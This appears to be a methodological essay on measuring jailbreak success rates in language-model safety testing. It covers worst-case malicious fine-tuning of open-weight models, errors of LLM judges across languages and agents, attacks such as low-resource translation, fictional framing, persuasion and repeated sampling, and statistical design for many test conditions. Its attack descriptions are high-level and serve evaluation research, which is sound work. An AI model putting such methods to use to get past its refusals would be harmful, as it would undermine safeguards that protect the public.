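In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested modified versions of gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released its weights. They first produced a version that refused almost no harmful requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained the model further to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

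A refusal score can be a poor measure of what such an attacker could do. On a test of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, but after the extra training it scored above the approximate human expert baseline of 20%. The original model didn't refuse any of the cybersecurity tasks. Further training improved its results on them only slightly, within the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

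Wallace and colleagues compared these versions with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, which the company had judged below its threshold for high risk. The tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little biological risk, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

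OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so the comparison understated what an attacker could already do with them and overstated the risk added by OpenAI's own model. But the test may have underestimated the worst case, because the training data were limited and the tools were simple. An attacker can also return to published weights years later with better methods, so a test done before release can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

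Wallace and colleagues add that developers should consider absolute risk as well as the increase over existing models. Otherwise, a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release appearing to add much risk.

### Whether prompt-attack scores matter for open weights

The case against prompt-attack scores is that they measure a safeguard the attacker can remove. Wallace and colleagues say that refusal tests give "useful signal" but have a key flaw, because they cover only the released version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of feasible modifications. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) argues that releasing any fine-tunable model also releases an "evil twin" with the same abilities and no safeguards. An attacker may not even need to do the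 tuning, since modified models are already on Hugging Face.

But many people who use an open-weight model never work with its weights directly. In Lyu and colleagues' threat model, a company tunes and hosts the model, and the attacker can only send it prompts. The same applies to a school's chatbot built on open weights. Pupils could find an unrestricted model elsewhere, but the school still needs to know what its own chatbot will tell them. A prompt-attack score for the exact version the school runs, including the system prompt and filters, helps it find out.

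Each argument is right about a different kind of attacker. A company that will host the model can use a prompt-attack score, provided it repeats the test after any tuning of its own. But the score is almost no evidence of what a determined person could do with the downloaded weights. To show that, a developer should report what the model can do after serious attempts to modify it, how much effort those attempts took, and how the result compares with what is already available.

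The conclusion could change if developers find safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The most promising candidate is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that there is less knowledge to recover. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that undoing filtering often takes much more computing power than undoing later safety training. In its own assessment of protein models, filtering was effective and left other abilities largely intact, but did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. A developer that relies on filtering therefore still has to test the model after it has been fine-tuned on the missing material.

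## Judging responses when the conditions vary

Changing a condition changes the form of a model's responses as well as how often they are harmful. A translated attack may draw an answer in two languages, one framed as fiction may draw a story, and an agent leaves a log of tool calls. In a long conversation, the harmful content may be spread over several answers. Developers usually check a judge on ordinary English answers to single messages, and it may be less accurate in other cells. A difference in measured ASR between two cells may therefore come from the judge rather than the model.

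Two rates describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that it marks as harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmless. With one response per goal, the expected result is:

measured ASR = sensitivity × true ASR + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true ASR)

Suppose the true ASR is 10% in both an English cell and a translated one, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% in both. If its specificity is 97% in English but 85% in translation, the measured ASRs are 11.7% and 22.5%. Translation appears to nearly double the risk only because the judge mislabels more harmless responses as harmful.

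A single accuracy figure can hide this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally unsafe systems on which the judge is equally accurate, but its sensitivity and specificity are 90% and 70% on one and 76% and 84% on the other.

### How judges' errors vary

Government AI institutes compared a judge with human annotators in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge and annotators disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, but on no more than 5% in four of the languages. In every non-English language where the institutes tested jailbreak prompts, those prompts produced the most disagreements, though they were also the largest category. The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful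 content, which the judge often marked as acceptable. A tester relying on that judge would underestimate the ASR in any cell where models tend to answer this way.

Agents seem to be even harder to judge. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of agents with tools, found that one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. Some passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of tools. The annotators in the agent study could also see the judges' verdicts, which may have made disagreement look rarer than it was.

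Judges can also do badly on English chat. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open-weight models under several attacks. It tested four published judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the subject. For plain requests, one judge was 45% accurate on responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

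These figures make the judges look worse than they would in an ordinary test, because people labelled only responses that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The labellers found only 1,437 of the flagged responses, or about 22%, to be harmful.

### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 goals from AdvBench, and scored the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gives each response a risk score. The third method uses the language model Qwen3-30B and a published rubric to judge whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. Each attack's rate below covers 150 cases, 50 on each model.

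| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translating requests into low-resource languages, which have little text for a model to learn from, ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final responses to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase. The classifier also wrongly counted at least 21 of these translations as successes, since it marked 40 of the 50 responses as successes and only 19 did more than translate the request.

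For the fictional scenario, it is harder to tell which judge was wrong. The classifier may have missed harmful content inside a story, or the rubric judge may have counted harmless fiction as help. Without human labels for each response, the disagreement shows only that at least one judge was unreliable or that the two were measuring different things.

Repeated attempts widened the gap between judges. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test, sending each unmodified request to Llama 2 once produced no successes under any judge. When they sent each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the ASR was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. Some of the responses without refusal phrases were incoherent text containing words from the request. An informal manual check found a rate of about 42%, so repetition probably did produce real successes, but on fewer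 than half of the requests that keyword matching counted.

The ranking of attacks also depended on how much searching each was allowed. On Vicuna, under the rubric, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% and the fictional scenario scored 32%. Rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while the fictional scenario had a single response. When the team cut rewriting to one search and allowed the fictional scenario five responses, rewriting scored 16% and the fictional scenario scored 66%. Cutting the searches reduced both the starting points and the attempts for rewriting, so the experiment can't show which reduction mattered more.

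Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment, and they claim no statistical significance for any difference. Nobody had validated the rubric judge on this task, and the model used as that judge also helped write or guide some of the attacks. Their records do not make clear which candidate responses each judge received, so the judges may have disagreed partly because they judged different responses. These weaknesses do not plausibly explain a 93-point gap on the translation attack, but I would not rely on the smaller differences.

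### False successes across many cells

Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless responses as harmful. A tester tries every goal under 36 combinations of conditions and counts a goal as broken if the judge marks any of the 36 responses as harmful. If the judge's errors are independent, she will count 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%, of the goals as broken even if the model never gave a harmful answer. To keep that share below 5%, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless response in 700.

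The judge's errors are unlikely to be fully independent across cells. If it wrongly marks the same 2% of goals as successes in every cell, the share of goals with a false success stays at 2% however many cells the tester adds. The inflation will usually fall between this case and full independence, and she can estimate it only by checking whether the false successes fall on the same goals.

Attacks that draw many responses have the same advantage. *A Coin Flip for Safety* studied one that draws up to 10,000 responses per goal. In one comparison, this attack had the highest measured ASR, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision on that attack (the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful).

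That correction is too large for goals with several flagged responses. If each flagged response independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, a goal with five has a 71% chance of at least one real success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

### Labelling responses in each important cell

To learn how a judge errs in a cell, people have to label some of that cell's responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include responses that the judge passed, because any harmful responses it missed are among them. If the tester labels 100 flagged and 100 passed responses but the judge flagged only 5% of the cell, she has to weight the flagged group at 5% and the passed group at 95% before calculating sensitivity and specificity.

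The annotators also need to understand the responses. For *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of persuasive jailbreaks in several languages, two native speakers labelled each example. The researchers hid which model had written each response, shuffled the order and reported agreement with the judge separately for each language. Agreement was higher on whether a response was safe than on finer grades of harm.

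Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate how many labels this takes. If a judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and the measured rate is 30%, a tester would need about 200 labels to get a confidence interval narrower than ten points, even with unlimited judged responses. At 200 per cell, the 675-cell grid would need 135,000 labels. The tester should therefore start by labelling responses from the default condition, the cell that looks worst, and at least one cell for each new language or form of output.

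Borrowing error rates from another cell takes less work but is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions rather than jailbreaks. A judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 if it guesses and 2 if it is perfect. For one judge marking biology answers, the sum was 1.09 on one model's answers and 1.38 on another's. Applying one set of rates to two models could produce a confident finding that the better model was worse.

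### Correcting a measured rate

Once the tester has error rates for a cell, she can solve the earlier equation for the true ASR:

corrected ASR = (measured ASR + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates for the judge in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, the draft that preceded the October 2026 release. The judge had a "false non-violating" rate of 17.1% and a "false violating" rate of 29.7%, which MLCommons also calls the false safe and false unsafe rates. Neither source states whether these are shares of all responses, of the judge's verdicts, or of the truly harmful and truly harmless responses.

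The 17.1% must be the share of harmful responses that the judge passed, and the 29.7% the share of harmless ones that it flagged, so its sensitivity is 82.9% and its specificity is 70.3%. Results for two other candidate judges on the same test set rule out the other readings. One had rates of 84.8% and 1.3%, and the other had 11.4% and 75.9%. If these were shares of all responses, at least 84.8% of the set would be harmful and at least 75.9% harmless, which is impossible because the total exceeds 100%. If they were shares of the responses each judge passed and flagged, respectively, the first judge's figures would make at least 84.8% of the set harmful, while the second's would make at most 24.1% harmful.

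Across 39 models, the judge marked 39.9% of responses to attacks as harmful. The corrected rate is (0.399 + 0.703 − 1) ÷ (0.829 + 0.703 − 1), or about 19%. For plain requests, the judge marked 20.1% as harmful, and the same calculation gives an impossible rate of −18%.

A judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of harmless responses should flag at least that share of any set, but this one flagged only 20.1% of responses to plain prompts. Goel and colleagues measured its error rates on attacked prompts, and those rates evidently don't hold for plain ones. Their 921 test items may also have been unusually hard to judge, in which case the 19% is unreliable too.

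This makes the published resilience gap of 19.8 points hard to interpret. Goel and colleagues used the same judge with and without attacks to keep the scores comparable, but one judge can have different error rates in the two conditions. Suppose the 19% rate under attack is right and the judge's sensitivity was 82.9% in both conditions. The true rate for plain requests could then be anywhere from 0% to 24%, depending on how many harmless answers the judge flagged, which would put the true gap between 19 and −5 points. MLCommons warned that the error rates of version 0.5 were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

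Correction also magnifies noise. Dividing by 0.532, as in this example, nearly doubles the sampling error, and uncertainty about the error rates adds more. If sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, the corrected figure is too noisy to be of much use. In Fiedler's simulations, estimates were more stable with a method that starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge's verdicts to reduce the noise.

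The formula also needs error rates for the same unit the tester is counting. Error rates for single responses can't be used to correct an attack success rate over ten attempts, or a count of goals that succeed in at least one of 36 cells. For those, the tester can have people read the flagged responses to each goal until they confirm a success, and check a sample of the goals with no flagged responses for missed successes.

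### Confirming successes and scoring usefulness

A second judge can remove many false successes before anyone reads them. If two judges each wrongly flag 2% of harmless responses and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.04%. The chance of at least one false success across 36 cells of harmless responses then falls from 52% to about 1.4%. But two judges that each catch 90% of real successes would together confirm only 81% of them.

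Judges tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that one judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on responses that three other judges had all got wrong. The second judge should therefore be a different kind of model from the first and should have had no part in guiding the attack. A person should still read the successes that an important conclusion depends on.

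Testers should also score usefulness separately from refusal. A response that only translates the request doesn't refuse, but it is useless to an attacker. One that opens with a warning may look like a refusal and still help her. The rubric in Nguyen and colleagues' study gives a refusal a score of zero and rates other responses from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing they are:

score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

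A score above 0.5 counts as a success. Two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5, so the response fails, but raising either rating to 4 gives 0.625. A judge that is one point more generous to fluent stories than to lists of instructions could therefore make fictional attacks look more effective. Publishing the separate ratings lets readers see how many successes depend on a single point.

A high score doesn't show that the advice would work. For harassment, the text itself may be the harm, as Nguyen and colleagues note, but help with a harmful activity may have to be correct and practical to count. In that case, an expert has to check the content, because convincing instructions can still be wrong.

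## Analysing many cells without fooling oneself

Human labels can correct a judge's bias, but every measured rate is still subject to chance, and the more cells a test has, the more likely it is that some of its results will mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that confidence intervals and significance tests can't make a comparison between unlike things valid. But even with a sound comparison and a perfect judge, chance can lead a tester to report an interaction that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

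### What 100 goals per cell can show

Suppose a tester runs 100 goals in each of four cells, with and without an attack under each of two system prompts, and draws one response per goal. If the ASR is near 50%, each cell's rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 points. The attack's effect under one system prompt is the difference between two cells, so its standard error is about 7 points. The interaction is the difference between two such effects, and its standard error is 10 points. Its 95% interval extends about 20 points either way, so a measured interaction of 15 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −5 to 35.

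The same 400 responses measure the attack's average effect much more precisely, to within about 10 points either way, because that comparison sets 200 responses against 200. To measure the interaction as precisely, the tester would need 1,600 responses, four times as many. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, quotes the statistician Byar, who also gave four times, and sixteen times for an interaction between three factors. Four times as many is enough only if the interaction is as large as the average effect. If it is half as large, the tester needs sixteen times the sample, as *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) points out.

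Large interactions are still easy to detect. Park and colleagues found a 56-point interaction with only 50 goals. With 100 goals per cell and rates near 50%, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a 28-point interaction, so a test of this size is best used to look for large effects.

At lower success rates the intervals are narrower, but the usual formula becomes unreliable. If none of 100 goals succeeds, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the attack never works. For the same result, the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 0% to 3.7%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Wilson intervals and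 simple Bayesian intervals performed well.

The Bayesian method also works for interactions. The tester starts by treating every ASR in a cell as equally likely, then updates this distribution with the results. She draws a few thousand rates for each of the four cells from the updated distributions, calculates the interaction for each set of four, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the calculated values.

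### Several responses to one goal

Testers usually send the same goals to every cell, and a goal that is easy in one cell tends to be easy in the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends exploiting this by comparing two models question by question, and the method works equally well for cells. For an interaction, the tester calculates one number per goal:

goal's interaction = result(both) − result(attack only) − result(system prompt only) + result(neither)

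Each result is the share of responses that succeeded, so with one response it is 0 or 1. The overall interaction is the average of the interactions calculated for each goal, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of goals. If results in every pair of cells have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for 100 goals narrows from ±20 percentage points to ±14, with no extra responses.

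Within a cell, correlation works against the tester. Five responses to each of 100 goals contain less information than 500 responses to different goals. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction:

effective sample size = responses ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of responses per goal and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same goal. If ρ is 0.5, the 500 responses are equivalent to about 167 independent ones, and at an ASR of 50% the standard error is 3.9 points rather than the naive 2.2. Miller found a larger correction on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

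Kaur gives an example of the information lost when a report mixes up goals and responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 harmful prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If each of the four prompts drew between one and five harmful responses, the share of harmful responses was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

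Goals can form clusters, for instance when several are paraphrases of one request. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. A jailbreak tester can likewise draw clusters of goals at random with replacement, keep every response to them from every cell, recalculate the rates and interactions, and repeat this a few thousand times. Bowyer and colleagues found that such resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples, so it is best kept for tests with several hundred goals.

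For a fixed number of responses, new goals usually add more precision than repeats. In Miller's example, where goals range evenly from impossible to certain, a second response to every goal cuts the variance by a third, whereas doubling the number of goals cuts it by half. Even unlimited responses to each goal would cut it by only two-thirds. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't help. It removes the randomness within each goal, but in the same example it triples the variance between goals, because a goal that succeeded 60% of the time now always succeeds.

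Adding goals also doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by variation in the rest of the set-up. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three automated judges score 141 responses to safety prompts and traced 73% of the variance in the average score to differences connected with the judges. The wording of system prompts causes the same problem. If the ASRs for different wordings of one role typically differ from their average by 8 points, a test of one wording can only estimate the role's average ASR to within about 16 points either way, even with a million goals.

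### The highest rate among equal cells

Suppose a tester runs 36 cells with 100 different goals in each, and the true ASR is 15% in all of them. She should expect the highest measured rate to be about 23% and the lowest about 8%. There is a one-in-five chance that at least one cell reaches 25% or more. Anyone who sees only the final table could easily mistake this chance variation for evidence that the combination in the highest cell is dangerous.

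*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this bias:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured rates across cells, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected highest value when drawing once per cell from a standard normal distribution, about 2.12 for 36 cells. In the example, h² is zero and σ is 3.6 points, so the overstatement is about 7.6 points. The exact calculation gives slightly more, because counts of rare successes are skewed. If real differences account for half the variance, σ rises to 5 points and the overstatement falls to a little over 5.

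The remedy is to choose the cell on one set of goals and measure it on another. Splitting the existing 100 goals in half would raise the standard error of the final measurement from 3.6 to 5 points. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that this added noise can outweigh the benefit when one option is clearly ahead, because the bias is large mainly in small samples and near-ties. Writing 100 new goals avoids the trade-off, and running them in one cell takes only 100 responses, compared with the 3,600 already collected.

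Fresh goals don't remove a judge's bias, which affects both rounds alike. The chosen cell may not be the worst one, either. If one cell had a true ASR of 25% and the other 35 had 15%, the 25% cell would have the highest measured ASR only about two times in three. On average, the first measurement overstates the worst cell's rate and the retest understates it, so the tester should retest several of the highest cells.

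### When to correct for many comparisons

If the tester compares each of 35 cells with the default condition at the usual 5% level, she should expect 1.75 false alarms even when no cell differs. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, so she tests each cell at the 0.14% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but she needs about twice the sample to have the same chance of detecting a real difference. The increase is smaller with fewer comparisons. In *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025), controlling the error across all effects raised the sample needed to detect two main effects and an interaction from 720 to 1,056.

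A strict correction makes sense before publishing a claim that two conditions interact, but much less sense for deciding which cells to investigate, because a false alarm wastes a few hundred responses and a missed weakness may reach the public. Kaur's decision rule makes this trade-off explicit. If deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should deploy only when the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to 100. Under Bonferroni, by contrast, a cell is presumed no worse than the default until the evidence against it is very strong.

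A reasonable compromise is to screen all the cells with a lenient threshold, then retest the flagged ones with a stricter one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits the screening stage because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells. A developer who sets that limit at 20% should expect at most about one flagged cell in five to be a false alarm. If she then retests five cells on new goals, she needs to correct for only five comparisons.

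A claim that every cell is below some limit needs no correction for multiple testing, but it is hard to support. The claim is false only if some cell is really above the limit, and a test at the 5% level would pass that cell at most 5% of the time. But all 36 cells have to pass, and with 100 goals per cell and a limit of 5%, each can have at most one successful attack. A model with a true ASR of 1% everywhere would pass in any one cell 74% of the time, but almost never in all 36 if the results are independent.

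### What a clean result rules out

On two of the models that Timm and colleagues tested, none of 1,000 random variants was a universal jailbreak. If the true share of universal jailbreaks were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3%, or roughly 3 divided by the sample size. A space of 10⁸ equally likely variants could still contain 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The bound also assumes that the procedure would have recognised every universal jailbreak in the sample. If screening and judging together missed half of them, the bound would double.

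Kaur applies this to benchmarks. If no attack succeeded on any of the 520 goals in AdvBench, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.57%. A model that gave harmful answers to 0.1% of such requests would still have a 59% chance of producing no harmful answers on the benchmark, and it would take 2,995 goals to bring that chance below 5%. At a rate of 0.01%, it would take 29,956 goals. Clean results are much more informative about common failures than rare ones. If the rate is known to be either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run on 458 goals multiplies the odds in favour of 0.5% by ten.

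All these bounds depend on counting the right unit. If a tester collects ten responses for each of 100 goals and none of the 1,000 is harmful, her upper bound on the share of vulnerable goals is about 3%, not 0.3%, because she has tested only 100 goals. The same applies to cells. If 25 cells drawn at random from the 675-cell grid all look safe, and the test of each is reliable, about 75 cells in the grid could still be unsafe. A covering array doesn't support even this bound, because its cells are not a random sample.

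Trials are harder to count when an attack is adaptive. If an expert sends 100 prompts, each shaped by the last answer, Kaur counts them as one trial, and a second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed. One failed campaign can still be strong evidence. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of vulnerable models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. But the tester can learn the 90% figure only by running the same campaign on models known to be vulnerable.

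### A rise from 14.3% to 71.4%

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested three attack techniques on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They report that the attack success rate rose from 14.3% with individual techniques to 71.4% with the techniques combined, and conclude that safety training doesn't generalise to combinations. The results from their table are below, with the techniques labelled A, B and C.

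| Techniques used | Harm categories with a success |
|---|---|
| A | 1 of 7 |
| A and B | 2 of 7 |
| A and C | 5 of 7 |
| B and C | 3 of 7 |
| A, B and C | 5 of 7 |
| None, B alone, C alone | Not reported |

The headline result compares success in one of seven categories with success in five of seven. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.10. That test treats the rows as independent, but the same seven categories appear in each. A paired test gives 0.125 if the one category where A succeeded on its own is among the five, and 0.22 if it isn't.

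These tests are conservative with so few data, and the result is still some evidence of an improvement. In a Bayesian comparison that starts with all rates equally likely, the probability that the full combination beats A alone is about 98%. But the 95% interval for the improvement runs from roughly 2 to 80 points, so the reported rise of 57 points is a very imprecise estimate.

Shida and colleagues prepared ten prompts per category, 70 in all, but the paper doesn't explain how ten results became one verdict on a category. The rule could matter a great deal, because if one success in ten was enough, and the prompts in a category were equally difficult and independent, success rates of about 1.5% and 12% per prompt would produce the reported category rates of 14.3% and 71.4%. Publishing the 70 individual results for each row would show how the verdicts were reached and make the comparison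 much more precise.

The table also can't show whether the techniques reinforce one another in general. Three of the eight possible cells are missing, including the one with no attack. B and C might each succeed on five categories alone, in which case combining them would lower the success rate. Only one interaction can be calculated from the reported cells, between B and C when A is present. It is 5 − 2 − 5 + 1 = −1 category, or −14 percentage points. One category in seven is well within noise, but it is certainly not evidence of synergy. Combining all three techniques did no better than combining A and C.

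### Sharing information between cells

A tester with many small cells can analyse each one separately, which is noisy, or pool them all, which hides their differences. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It estimates every cell but pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of similar cells. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework and software for this from the UK AI Security Institute. A model in the same style, for a test that varies attacks and system prompts, could be:

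successes ~ Binomial(K, p)

log-odds(p) = μ + A[a] + S[s] + AS[a, s] + G[g]

A[a] ~ Normal(0, σ_A), and likewise for S, AS and G

The first line describes K responses to goal g under attack a and system prompt s, each succeeding with probability p. In the second line, μ is the overall level, A[a] is how much attack a raises the log-odds, and S[s] is the same for system prompt s. AS[a, s] is their interaction, and G[g] is how easy goal g is, which the model includes because the same goal appears in many cells. The last line assumes that the attacks' effects vary around zero with standard deviation σ_A, which the model estimates from the data. If the interactions look like noise, σ_AS will be small and the model will pull them all towards zero. A fuller version would add a term for each goal under each attack, since different attacks succeed on different goals.

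Suppose one of 36 cells has a measured rate of 23% when the average is 15% and sampling error is 3.6 points. If the cells' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, real differences account for about 41% of the measured variance, and the model's estimate for that cell is close to 15 + 0.41 × 8, or 18%. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the estimate is 22%. Pulling estimates toward the average in this way largely corrects the selection bias, which is why Luettgau and colleagues claim that one joint model needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons.

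That claim depends on the model's assumptions. A normal distribution makes extreme cells unlikely, so the model may pull one very weak cell among many strong ones too far towards the average, and such a cell is just what a safety tester is looking for. The starting assumptions about the σ terms matter too. One example in *HiBayES* sets the expected spread between two subject areas at around 0.1 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points near a rate of 50%. The example has thousands of answers, enough to override this assumption, but in a test with a few cells of 20 responses, the same setting could nearly erase real differences.

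Two of the framework's recommendations need care. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. But models with 50 successes in 100 attempts and 10 in 20 would pass this test, although their true rates could differ by more than 20 points. Calculating an interval for the difference is safer. They also say that a simple average overstates a model's performance when the easier subject has more questions, which is true only if the subjects should count equally. An estimate of average risk should weight the subjects according to real use.

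Evidence that hierarchical models help comes mostly from capability tests. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that when the amount of data changed, a hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning changed a quarter as much as estimates from resampling clusters. Strong starting assumptions also produce stable estimates, so this stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, applied a similar approach to 22 AI models and three benchmarks for NIST. Their statistical models gave much the same averages as simpler methods, with more efficient estimates of uncertainty. NIST notes that the approach makes more assumptions but offers some ways to check them. A tester should publish the raw rate for each cell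 beside the model's estimate, and retest any cell where the two differ widely.

### A plan for 36 cells

A tester could cut the 675-cell grid to 36 cells by using three attacks, three system prompts, two tool set-ups, two conversation lengths and one model version. She should keep the settings that matter most for her threat model, because the results won't cover the other 639 cells.

Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models. Adapted to an interaction, it becomes:

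n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + 4σ² ÷ R) ÷ δ²

Here n is the number of goals and δ is the smallest interaction worth detecting. The variance of the true interaction from goal to goal is ω², and σ² is the average variance of single responses to the same goal in the same cell. R is the number of responses per goal in each of the four combinations being compared. The constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size δ. (Anyone checking Miller's own example should note that its assumptions give ω² = 1/12, not the stated 1/9, so it needs about 727 questions instead of 969.)

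Suppose σ² is 1/6, as in Miller's example, and the true interaction varies across goals with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so ω² is 0.09. With 150 goals and one response per goal in every cell, the test could detect interactions of these sizes.

| Interaction | R | Smallest detectable |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and length, averaged over attacks and system prompts | 9 | 9 points |
| Two attacks and two system prompts, averaged over tools and length | 4 | 12 points |
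| Any four single cells | 1 | 20 points |

The averages are more precise because every cell contributes to them. A tester who cares about a particular group of four cells should collect more responses for those cells.

The whole plan has three stages, each with new goals.

| Stage | Cells | Goals | Responses per goal in each cell | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 36 | 30 | 2 | 2,160 |
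| Main test | 36 | 150 | 1 | 5,400 |
| Confirmation | 8 | 200 | 3 | 4,800 |

The total is 12,360 responses, slightly fewer than the 12,500 for the 25-cell covering array. A scripted conversation counts as one response because the judge scores only the last answer. The plan also needs 380 different goals, and finding them may be harder than paying for the responses.

The pilot replaces the guesses about ω² and σ² with estimates, and its repeated responses let the tester separate the two. She should also have several judges score the same pilot responses, which requires no new responses from the target model. Messing used a pilot this way to project the precision of other designs. In the safety example, using three judges and three wordings of the judges' instructions instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design at 120 times the cost would have cut it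 by only another 5%. If the pilot shows that goals vary more than expected, the tester can add goals to the main test before seeing any of its results.

In the main test, she can rotate three wordings of each system prompt across the goals, so the result doesn't depend on one wording. She then fits a hierarchical model and picks cells for confirmation: the default condition, the five with the highest estimates, and two drawn at random from the rest.

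With 200 new goals and three responses each, a cell's average success rate per response will have an interval of about 5 points either way under the same assumptions. If goals' success rates correlate at 0.5 between two cells, the tester has an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference between the default and any one of the five suspicious cells, after correcting for five comparisons. If a cell has no successes, she can report with 95% confidence that its ASR at three attempts is below 1.5% for goals like these.

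## Reporting the results and using them in decisions

A leaderboard usually shows one percentage, but no single percentage will serve the school, the weapons developer and a researcher comparing attacks. The tester should publish enough data from the 36-cell plan's 12,360 responses for each of them to calculate the figure they need.

- The cells she tested, which of them an attacker can reach, and any she planned but dropped.
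- The ASR in each cell, with the number of goals and an interval.
- The mean over cells, with the weights used.
- The highest ASR, measured again on new goals.
- Union coverage, with the total number of responses per goal.
- The attempt budget, and the ASR at several budgets.
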